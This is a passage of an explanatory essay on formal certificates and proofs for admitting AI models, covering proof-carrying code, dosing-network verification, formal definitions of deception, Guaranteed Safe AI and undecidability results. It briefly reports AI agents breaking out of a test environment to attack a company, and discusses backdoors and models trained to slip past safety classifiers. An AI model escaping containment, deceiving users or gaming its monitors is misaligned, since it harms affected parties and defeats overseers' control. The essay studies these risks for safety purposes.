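# Formal certificates for admitting trained models and training runs

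## What is a certificate for a model or a training run?

A formal certificate is data that a small program can check mechanically. If the program accepts the certificate, that establishes a precisely stated claim. Programmers already use certificates to show that an answer is correct, or that code cannot overwrite memory that doesn't belong to it. Some AI researchers now want developers to supply certificates before anyone deploys a trained model or relies on a training run. Whether that makes sense depends a good deal on what kind of object a trained model is.

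### A network and one step of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. The building block is the neuron. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and, in many networks, applies a rule named ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two neurons are enough for an example:

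$$f(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Suppose $a=1$ and $b=-1$. For $x$ below 0, both neurons give zero, so $f(x)=0$. Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active and $f(x)=x$. Above 1, both are active and $f(x)=x-(x-1)=1$. The output therefore stays between 0 and 1 for every input. This bound may matter if the output sets how far a valve opens, with 0 for shut and 1 for fully open.

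A network with billions of weights is also a fixed function once training ends, because its weights no longer change. A language model takes a text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Other software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the function again.

Developers do not choose the weights by hand. They start from some initial values, run the network on examples, measure the error with a formula called the loss, $L$, and shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

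$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla L$ is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Suppose the training data contain one example, with input 2 and correct output 0.5. The network above outputs 1. The slopes of the squared error are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ changes the weights to $a=0.8$ and $b=-1.1$. The output for input 2 is then 0.5. A large training run consists of many thousands of such updates, usually with a more complicated rule and a batch of examples at each step.

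That step also had an unintended effect. For inputs above 1, the function is now $1.1-0.3x$, which gives $-0.4$ at $x=5$, but a valve opening cannot be negative. Tests on inputs from 0 to 3 would not reveal the problem. The earlier argument about the range was correct, but it applied only to the old weights.

### Certificates and checkers

"For every real number $x$, $f(x)$ lies between 0 and 1" is a specification, a precise mathematical statement of the property to be proved. A certificate for the original weights could be a table with three rows, one for each stretch of the number line, listing which neurons are active there and what formula results. The checker is the small trusted program that reads the weights and the table, then accepts or rejects. It has to confirm that the stretches cover the whole line, that the neurons are active where the table lists them as active, and that each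 formula stays between 0 and 1, but it does not have to find the table.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes the general pattern. A program returns an answer together with a certificate, also called a "witness", and a checker accepts only if the witness proves that the answer is correct for the given input. One of the paper's examples is deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured red or green so that every edge joins two different colours. If the answer is yes, the witness is the colouring. If the answer is no, the witness can be a closed loop with an odd number of edges, because colours cannot alternate around an odd loop. The user doesn't need to know that every graph that can't be coloured this way contains such a loop, or to understand the program that found it. Even if the program is very complicated or has errors, a correct checker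 will reject its wrong answers.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim and complete if it accepts every true one. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a program can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Designers of safety checks generally insist on soundness and tolerate some incompleteness, so you can conclude little from a rejection. McConnell and colleagues point out that a failed check may mean that the answer is wrong, or only that the witness is wrong.

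Certificates are attractive because checking one can take far less work than finding it. For example, in September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, found the two prime factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a list of factoring challenges. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the search used a known algorithm and took about 4,900 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), at an estimated cost of $414,000. The result fits on two lines, and *New RSA number factored* prints it in full. Each factor has 130 digits, so multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes $130 \times 130 = 16{,}900$ one-digit products, which a computer finishes in a moment.

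Multiplying those two numbers confirms that their product is RSA-260, but showing that they are prime needs a separate check. A certificate establishes only the claim it was made for, so related claims need their own certificates.

The gap in computing time between factoring and multiplication applies to published methods, and nobody has proved that factoring must be slow. Rumours circulated in November 2026 that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast method, though neither had announced one, according to the Russian site ixbt.com (*OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA*, 2026). A practical fast method would badly weaken RSA encryption, but multiplying the factors would still be just as good a way to check a factorization.

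### Proof-carrying code

The idea of requiring a proof before admission dates from the 1990s. An operating system gains speed if applications can run their own code inside its kernel, the privileged core of the system, but a faulty or hostile program there can damage everything else. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed requiring the code's supplier to prove it harmless. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) developed the method further.

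The host begins by publishing a safety policy. The 1996 experiment used packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network packets to pass to an application. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards. It also barred changes to certain reserved registers.

A fixed procedure then turns the supplier's program into a logical formula, working back from the last instruction to the first. Each instruction that reads memory adds the condition that the address is readable, and each one that writes adds the condition that it is writable. If the formula holds, no execution of the program can break the policy. The supplier proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program. The host recomputes the formula from the code it received, checks the proof against it, and then runs the program without further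 checks. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula will normally change too, so the proof will no longer fit. Any altered code that still passes the check also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tried this on four filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Their theorem prover found proofs in about 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help, and the host checked them in 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C code. The filters also ran roughly ten times faster than under the standard arrangement, in which the kernel interprets the program and checks its memory accesses at run time.

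The policy put no condition on the filter's answer, so a filter that picked out exactly the wrong packets would have passed. The host had defined "safe" to mean that the program would not damage the kernel, which is a reasonable requirement for an operating system.

### When nobody wrote the code

The programmers who wrote those packet filters knew why each memory access was in bounds. Longer programs contain loops, and a proof about a loop needs an invariant, a fact that stays true on every iteration. Necula considered finding invariants the main difficulty. He hoped that compilers would eventually produce the proofs by carrying over what the source program already guarantees.

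Learned weights have no source program, so there is nothing to carry over from one. In the example above, one training example and a step size set $a$ to 0.8, and no programmer can explain what that value is for.

The old policy, memory safety, is also too easy to satisfy. A plain network runs a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and ReLUs, and its code uses memory in the same way whatever the weights are, so a proof of memory safety would hold equally for a harmless network and a dangerous one. A useful proof has to concern the network's outputs, and the work this takes can grow quickly with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active or not, so $n$ of them allow up to $2^n$ combinations. For two ReLUs that limit is four (though one of the four combinations cannot occur in the example), and for twenty it is more than a million. A prover must deal with every combination or find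 an argument that covers many at once.

Komendantskaya (2025) observes in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that people usually turn to machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm. If nobody can write a program that recognises pedestrians, nobody is likely to have a full mathematical definition of a pedestrian either. The specifications people can write tend to be narrower.

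### Model claims, run claims and system claims

Someone who asks for proof that a model is safe might be asking for quite different things.

A model claim is about what a given set of weights computes. For example, "the output stays between 0 and 1" is true of the weights $(1,-1)$ but false of $(0.8,-1.1)$.

A run claim describes how the weights were produced. "One step from $(1,-1)$, on the example $(2, 0.5)$ with step size 0.1, gives $(0.8,-1.1)$" is a run claim. Anyone can confirm that it is true by redoing the arithmetic, but the resulting network violates the output range. Conversely, a developer could lie about the whole training history of a network whose outputs are provably in range. Necula made a related complaint that cryptographic signatures on software show who produced a program, but even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. Still, some questions are only about origin,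 such as whether a developer trained on data it had promised to leave out, and a proof about the finished function may not answer them.

A system claim describes what happens in the world when the model is part of a larger system. In Komendantskaya's example, a neural network controls the acceleration of a car following another car that moves at constant speed. If the car closes the gap at speed $v$ and can brake at rate $B$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2B$ to avoid a collision. The model claim is that whenever the gap exceeds this distance, the network outputs a command to brake at rate $B$ or harder. A further proof converts the network's scaled numbers into physical units, and another combines the result with the equations of motion to show that the cars never touch.

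At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres, so a gap of 45 metres is enough. On a wet road, braking might reach only 4 metres per second squared, and then the car needs 50 metres and hits the one in front. The network gave the right command and the proof about it is still correct, but the equations described a dry road.

An admission rule lets a model be deployed, or a training run be accepted, only if the applicant supplies stated evidence. For these claims the rules would look roughly like this:

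- Model claim: deploy weights $W$ only if the checker accepts a certificate that, for every input $x$ in a stated set, the output $f_W(x)$ meets the specification.
- Run claim: accept a training run only if the checker accepts a certificate that the stated code, applied to the stated data and starting weights, produced $W$.
- System claim: put the system into operation only if the checker accepts a certificate that, within a stated world model (a mathematical description of the environment), the probability of a stated harm stays below a stated limit, and somebody accountable has judged that the world model fits the place where the system will run.

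No checker can do the last part of the system rule.

### What the errors cost

A rule of this kind can admit an unsafe model or refuse a safe one. Admitting an unsafe model allows it to do harm, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Refusing a safe model deprives people of its use and gives developers a reason to press for a weaker specification or to release the model where no such rule applies.

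Safe things are sometimes refused for trivial reasons. Necula and Lee report that their theorem prover sometimes got stuck until a person supplied a missing fact of arithmetic, for example that a number greater than zero is also at least zero. Without a proof, the host would have refused the code even if it was safe.

How strict to be depends on the ratio of the two costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is unsafe, $C_A$ the cost of admitting an unsafe one and $C_R$ the cost of refusing a safe one. Admitting has the lower expected cost when

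$$p < \frac{C_R}{C_A + C_R}$$

If admitting an unsafe model is 999 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the probability $p$ that a model is unsafe must be below one in a thousand to justify admitting it. A certificate lowers $p$, but only for the kinds of harm its specification covers. If the specification leaves out the main danger, a sound checker can admit dangerous models even though it correctly verifies that they meet the specification.

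Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want hardware that will not run code without a proof of compliance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of sufficiently risky systems to supply quantitative guarantees relative to a world model. Critics think nobody can specify the important harms or describe the world accurately enough for such proofs to mean much. The proposers partly agree. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to formalise, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems carrying such proofs will generally not be neural networks. The question is whether people can use certificates to decide which trained models to deploy and which training runs to accept when most of what they mean by safety has no precise statement.

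## Which safety properties can be stated precisely enough to prove?

How precisely a safety property can be stated depends mostly on what it refers to. Ordinary mathematics is enough if the property involves only a network's inputs and outputs, but if it involves a patient or a road, someone must first describe that patient or road in equations. Honesty, the absence of hidden goals, and not helping with serious harm are harder still, and nobody has written a formal statement of any of them that covers what people ordinarily mean by it.

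### Properties of the network alone

The requirement that the valve opening stay between 0 and 1 can be stated in terms of the network alone. So can monotonicity, which requires that $f(x) \le f(x')$ whenever $x \le x'$. In a credit-scoring network, this could mean that a higher income never lowers the score when everything else stays the same.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write out two more. A network is locally robust at an input $x^*$ if small changes to that input leave the answer alone:

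$$d(x^*,x)\le\varepsilon \implies f(x)=f(x^*)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that counts as small. A network is fair with respect to feature $i$, say a person's sex, if changing that feature alone never changes the answer:

$$x_j=x'_j\ \text{ for all } j\neq i \implies f(x)=f(x')$$

Researchers have proved input-output properties for real networks, including some for aircraft collision avoidance.

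A precise formula can still be a poor definition of safety. If the network misclassifies the original photograph, the robustness formula requires it to misclassify every similar photograph in the same way. A lender's network that ignores race but relies on postcode can satisfy the fairness formula and still disadvantage one group. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network, but gives fairness as an example of a desirable property that people can still formalise.

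### A dosing network for vancomycin

Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and may fail to cure the patient if it is too low. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that a neural network choosing the doses would never raise the drug's concentration above a safe limit, $C_{safe}$, however long the treatment lasted.

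"Do not overdose the patient" is about blood, and the network only handles numbers. The team therefore started with a world model, a standard equation that treats the body as a single container. It gives the concentration $t$ hours after a dose $D$:

$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

The constants $k_a$ and $k_e$ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and $V_d$ is the volume the drug spreads through. The concentration rises until $t^*=\ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a-k_e)$, then falls. This peak time depends on the patient but not on the dose, so a dose $D$ never adds more than $\kappa D$ to the concentration, where $\kappa$ is a constant we can calculate for each patient by putting $t^*$ into the equation.

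Now the aim can become a property of the network. If the current concentration is $c$, the room left is $C_{safe}-c$, and the next dose must fit into it:

$$c+\kappa f(c)\le C_{safe}\quad\text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{safe}$$

Suppose the limit is 20 units and each milligram adds at most 0.01 units. At a concentration of 12, the network may give up to 800 milligrams, and at 20 it may give none. Marabou, the solver that checks the network, can only handle linear constraints, and the inequality is linear in $c$ and $f(c)$.

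This property covers a single dose. Sirman and colleagues extended it to a whole course of treatment with a proof by induction in Rocq, a proof assistant. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due. The theorem requires the gap between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak, so every earlier dose has already peaked and its contribution can only decline. The new dose adds no more than the difference between the limit and what remains of the earlier doses. The total therefore stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies. The induction does not depend on $f$ being a neural network, so the theorem holds for any dosing rule that satisfies the inequality and never gives a negative dose.

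The network was small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. It took drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs and produced one dose every 12 hours. Its training data came from a simulation of 50 patients under a simple dosing rule. The property covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms and whose temperature and white blood cell count also fall within stated ranges.

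Sirman and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, since they only wanted to show that a network could meet the specification. They assume Marabou's result in Rocq, without a certificate that Rocq could check, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole argument. They also had to change the property because Marabou could not handle the original inequality. They split the range at 99% of $C_{safe}$ and required the dose above this point to be smaller than a tiny amount, which they count as zero. They warn that other systems may not have any linear property that is sufficient.

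The specification leaves out half of the clinical aim, which is to treat the infection. A controller that gave almost no vancomycin would satisfy it, and the patient might die. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the general problem that a specification can be good enough to verify one program but too permissive to rule out wrong ones.

The world model has gaps as well. It models vancomycin as a drug that patients swallow, but hospitals give it through a drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The published formula for total concentration also adds up only the doses that the network has given. Drug already in the blood affects the choice of the first dose but is left out of later calculations. If a patient starts at 18 units and the limit is 20, 9 of those units might remain twelve hours later. The formula would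 still feed the network a concentration of 2 at most, and the next dose could add 18 more, which would put the real total over the limit. Rocq accepted the theorem even though it does not cover this patient's real concentration. In practice, a blood test would pick up the old drug, and the induction seems to work just as well with it included.

### "The model does not deceive its user"

Deception is harder to define precisely than a concentration, which everyone at least knows how to measure. There are several ways one might try to define it.

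The crudest property that can be stated precisely is a ban on certain strings, such as "I am a human being". A few lines of code can check a response against the list. For some harms, a list is nearly enough. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for privacy leaks with a list of 3,294 e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, and a model that prints one of these addresses has leaked it. A list can't cover deception in the same way, because whoever writes it would have to foresee every lie in every wording, and a model can also mislead with statements that are all true or by leaving out the one fact that matters. Banning "I am a human being" would also block a novelist who wants the sentence in a dialogue.

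A classifier, a second network that scores each response for deceptiveness, handles paraphrase better. But the people who label its training examples must be able to tell which responses are deceptive, and the wording often isn't enough. "The last train leaves at 23:40" may be true on weekdays and false on Sundays. To check that sentence, the classifier needs the timetable as input. To distinguish a lie from a mistake, it also needs a record of the information the model had.

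Calling a statement a lie usually means that the speaker did not believe it, so one could require a model to assert a proposition $\varphi$ only if it believes $\varphi$. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this calls for a reliable way of extracting "beliefs" from an AI system, which is difficult when the system is a black box. A proof would need a function that maps the network's internal numbers to its beliefs, and would be only as reliable as that function. Even if the function were perfect, the rule would still allow the model to mislead people with true statements.

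*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines belief and intention through behaviour in a formal game, which avoids the need to read a system's internals. An agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about $\varphi$ if $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision, $T$ has a false belief about $\varphi$, and $S$ does not believe $\varphi$. Roughly, $S$ intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, a weak player acts so that its opponent, who wrongly believes it is strong, does not attack. The definition works for a game with a short list of moves and known goals, but a conversation with a stranger has neither.

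The remaining option is to define deception by its effect on the user. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive, regardless of intention, if its signals lead the receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. A specification based on this definition might require the probability of such an outcome to stay below some limit $\delta$ within a stated model of users. This would cover misleading truths and omissions, but not lies that nobody believes or that bring the system no benefit.

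The proof also needs a model of how people form beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. No chatbot can pass if the set includes people who misunderstand everything, but leaving them out makes the proof depend on an assumption about who will use the chatbot.

### Learned specifications

A specification that contains a trained classifier can still be precise enough to prove, because the classifier is a fixed function and can appear in a theorem.

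Xie and colleagues use the example of a car that must slow down at stop signs. A stop sign is as hard to define as a pedestrian, so they train a second network $g$ to detect stop signs and then try to prove, for every image $x$:

$$g(x)=\text{yes}\implies f(x)=\text{decelerate}$$

A proof shows only that the driving network brakes whenever the detector fires, not that the detector fires at real stop signs. If the detector always answered "no", the statement would be true for any driving network. Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to keep both networks from making the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks.

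Xie and colleagues' experiments were very small. For traffic signs, they shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels and used a simpler property, which requires the main network to predict a class whenever the detector for that class fires. All the traffic-sign networks passed. On handwritten digits, the solver timed out once and found counterexamples in every other case. The researchers think the low resolution explains the traffic-sign results.

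Wadhwa and colleagues apply the idea to language models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. For a given prompt, their program, BEAVER, builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. It checks each finished response with a fixed test, which may be a classifier. If the responses that have passed have a total probability of 0.70 and those that have failed have a total of 0.25, the remaining 0.05 is unresolved, so the probability that the model gives an acceptable response lies between 0.70 and 0.75. The interval contains the true probability at every stage and narrows as the search continues.

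In one experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues used a toxicity classifier, Detoxify, to test responses to 300 adversarial prompts, with each response capped at 32 tokens. They counted a prompt as safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of giving a response that passed, so a "safe" prompt could still have a 10% chance of a response that the classifier considers toxic. For Gemma-3-12B, their program certified 281 prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 18 undecided. For Qwen3-4B, it certified 54 as risky and 142 as safe. These results apply only to the weights, prompts, length limit and token-sampling method used. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the chosen test.

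So a learned specification can carry a proof, and the proof establishes a relation between two networks. To get from there to actual harm takes one more step:

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{flagged})+P(\text{harm and not flagged})$$

A certificate can bound the first term on the right. The second term is the rate of harmful responses the classifier misses, and people can only estimate it by examining responses. If the certificate bounds the first term at 0.1% and reviewers estimate that 2% of responses are harmful but unflagged, the total is about 2.1%, and a tighter proof would hardly change it.

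Training can also increase the second term. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. A developer who trains a model until it satisfies a known classifier may end up with a valid certificate for a model whose harmful responses are the ones that classifier misses.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues combine these pieces into a general scheme called Guaranteed Safe AI. The specification states which effects of a system are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to a world model. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Ideally, society would decide collectively how much risk to accept.

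The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a sound upper limit on the probability that it won't. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an estimate of that limit which converges as the verifier gets more computing time. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
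|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a learned black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models with a proof that they follow from physics | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 2: rules in plain language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with learned parts for human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
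| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: ad hoc tests; 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The vancomycin limit would be a level 3 specification, and the stop-sign rule would be level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

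A strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model. If a system provably meets its specification in the world model for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong at each step with probability at most $\epsilon$, then the real system meets the specification with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

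### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of the framework argue that proofs apply to symbols, and that we don't have complete symbolic rules for physics, biology or human behaviour. One proposed application is a system that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a limit. The critics argue that predicting what a new virus would do requires simulating years of its activity inside a human body. By comparison, researchers in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, stripped-down bacterial cell. Simulating a virus in a human body would also require data about that particular body.

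Misinformation may be even harder to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or a private e-mail, so it isn't clear whose mind the model should describe. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. The critics expect, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They consider present-day physics accurate enough for the purpose, but concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not provide. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but it supports writing the assumptions down, while critics object mainly to calling the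 result a guarantee.

A bolder reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow so easily, because a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a verifier has to account for everything that might go wrong. The planner's model might also be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

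The critics have a point about the wider proposal, but proponents have a better case for narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues include both in the same paper. Their "low-hanging fruit" includes machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that only work in a permitted place or for a limited time. Proving that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a fixed list requires no simulation of the human body, but a new pathogen that isn't on the list would get through.

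Safety can also be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers don't need to define "pedestrian" to require that a car not hit anything. They can then try to prove that the car meets this requirement, using conservative assumptions about what its cameras miss.

### Software without a specification

Ordinary software often lacks good specifications too. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, argues that most ordinary software has no coherent specification, and that for much of it nobody could write one. The exceptions are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (small operating-system cores), which have clear boundaries and intended behavior that users agree on and simple mathematics can describe. An article in *Communications of the ACM* likewise calls specification the "Achilles' heel"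 of formal verification, because specifications keep changing and tend to be ambiguous, inconsistent or wrong.

This happens even with the PDF format, which has a published standard. Programs that open PDFs try to repair faulty files so that users don't blame the program, and each repairs them differently. Galois could not classify most files in a large collection as good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification matched neither what existing programs do nor what anyone had agreed they should do.

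A general-purpose chatbot is harder to specify formally than the PDF format, because its users disagree about what a good answer is and its effects have no clear boundary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agents, treats translating plain-language requirements into formal ones as a separate research problem, because the translation limits what any later verification can establish. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them differ. Someone would still have to choose between the specifications, and Galois doubts that making proofs easier to produce will help with that.

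The argument is mainly about complete specifications, though. Galois itself points to Rust, whose compiler guarantees that programs written in safe Rust will not make memory errors, whatever they are for. Similarly, a hospital could require proof that a dosing controller never exceeds its upper limit before using it, but would still need a clinical trial to find out whether it cures infections.

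## Do undecidability and hardness results rule certificates out?

Once a developer and a regulator have agreed on an exact property, such as an upper limit on a dose, someone still has to prove that the model has it. Several classical theorems limit what mechanical procedures can establish about programs, but they mostly concern procedures that must give the right answer for every program, which an admission rule doesn't have to do. Some recent papers nevertheless conclude from these theorems that nobody can certify AI systems as safe.

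### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in a slightly different form, that no program can determine for every program whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program $H$ could. Then someone could write a program $D$ that takes a program's text, uses $H$ to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, $D$ stops exactly when $H$ predicts that it won't, so $H$ is wrong about $D$.

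Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost every property of what a program computes. A property is semantic if it depends only on what output the program gives for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By the theorem, no procedure that always finishes can correctly decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program. The theorem assumes a language that can express any computation, with no limit on memory or running time.

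A program that breaks out of a test environment does so while it runs, and its final output may not show it. In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) therefore argue from the halting problem. They construct a program that first simulates a program $e$ and then runs a program $Q$ that is known to be unsafe. The new program is unsafe if $e$ halts, because $Q$ then runs, and safe if $e$ never halts. A procedure that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem. The argument assumes that at least one unsafe program exists and that the simulation neither causes a violation itself nor prevents the one that $Q$ causes.

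### One exploit or every input

Kang and Kim wrote about two events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model, many with proofs in the proof assistant Lean. In both cases, a statistical model generated candidates, and a mechanical check identified the exploits or proofs that worked.

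Let $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that program $P$, run on input $x$ for $s$ steps, has violated the specification. Anyone can check this by running $P$ for $s$ steps. The two claims of interest are then:

$$\text{unsafe: } \exists x\,\exists s\;\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)\qquad\qquad \text{safe: } \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

A single exploit proves that $P$ is unsafe, but no list of passed tests proves that it is safe, because an untested input may still cause a violation. In logic, a claim that some case passes a mechanical check is $\Sigma_1$, and a claim that every case passes is $\Pi_1$. "This theorem has a proof" is $\Sigma_1$, since one proof establishes it. The mathematicians wanted a $\Sigma_1$ claim, while the people relying on the test environment wanted a $\Pi_1$ claim, that the environment was safe. OpenAI had tested and validated that environment, but its agents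 combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Kang and Kim prove that an AI's failure to find an exploit does not, in general, show that a program is safe. Suppose the AI proposes candidates for a problem one after another, up to some budget, and answers "no" if they all fail a check. Every "yes" is correct, because it comes with a candidate that passed the check. If the "no" answers were wrong for only finitely many problems, someone could list those exceptions in a table, consult the table first, and run the search for everything else. This procedure would answer every problem correctly, which is impossible if the question is undecidable. The search must therefore miss infinitely many exploits, however good the AI is and however large the budget, as long as a computer can calculate both the candidates and the budget.

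Without a budget, a search that eventually tries every candidate will find any exploit that exists. If the program is safe, the search runs forever, and an observer can't tell whether the program is safe or the search hasn't reached an exploit yet.

A better AI finds more exploits within a given budget, but we can't infer from the theorem how many it would miss among the programs people actually use. Kang and Kim also treat assurance as all or nothing, which seems too strict for ordinary engineering. If a system runs without failure on three billion inputs drawn at random from those it will meet in use, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a billion. That estimate is of little use against an attacker, who chooses inputs to cause failures.

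### Judging one model at a time

Undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts every program correctly, but it doesn't rule out proving a particular program safe, as Kang and Kim themselves emphasise. "There is a proof that $P$ is safe" is a $\Sigma_1$ claim, even though the proof covers every input. Under an admission rule, the applicant must find the proof. The host refuses any program that comes without one and doesn't have to decide whether the program is safe.

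A sound rule will refuse some safe programs, and this is unavoidable when programs are unrestricted. If every safe program had a proof in the checker's formal theory, we could run two searches side by side, one for an exploit and one for a proof of safety. One of them would always succeed, so together they would decide safety for every program. That is impossible, so some safe programs have no proof in that theory.

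How much undecidability matters depends on which programs people need. Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy let programs jump only forwards, so a filter of 47 instructions executes at most 47 of them and stops, and the halting problem doesn't arise. The policy excluded filters with harmless loops, but suppliers could write useful filters without loops.

Developers can likewise build models with the proof in mind. If a developer feeds the output of an enormous network into the two-neuron valve function with its original weights, the result stays between 0 and 1 whatever that network computes, and the proof is the same three-row table as before. Kang and Kim recommend designing systems that contain AI agents so that their safety is proved before deployment, since a proof may be impossible to find afterwards. Requiring the applicant to supply the proof also helps against deliberate tricks,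 such as backdoors that inspection cannot find, because the host can refuse a model that lacks a proof without finding the backdoor.

This answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one. A sound but incomplete rule is still a ban on language models if no useful model can satisfy it. The theorems don't settle whether a useful model could satisfy such a rule.

They have much less to do with run claims, since each of those concerns one computation that has already finished.

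### Finite networks and the doubling of cases

Strictly speaking, undecidability doesn't apply to real machines. A computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle one could check every state it can reach. For a network with a finite set of inputs, an even simpler check would be to run it on every input.

This helps little in practice because the lists are too long. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. At a billion billion prompts per second, checking them all would take $10^{82}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old.

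ReLU networks allow a better method, because the network is linear wherever the same neurons stay active. For example, we can check whether the output of the valve network after its training step, $0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, is ever negative for inputs from 0 to 5. The first ReLU passes its input through unchanged over the whole range, so it needs no separate cases. The second is inactive up to $x=1$ and active above it, so two linear problems cover the infinitely many inputs in the range. In the inactive case the output is $0.8x$, which is never negative. In the active case it is $1.1-0.3x$, which is negative when $x$ exceeds about 3.67.

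Each additional ReLU that could be either active or inactive can double the number of linear problems, so 300 such ReLUs could produce $2^{300}$ problems, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that this isn't just a weakness of the method. They claimed that the following problem is NP-complete: given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, is there an input that meets the input constraints and whose output meets the output constraints? A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

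The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

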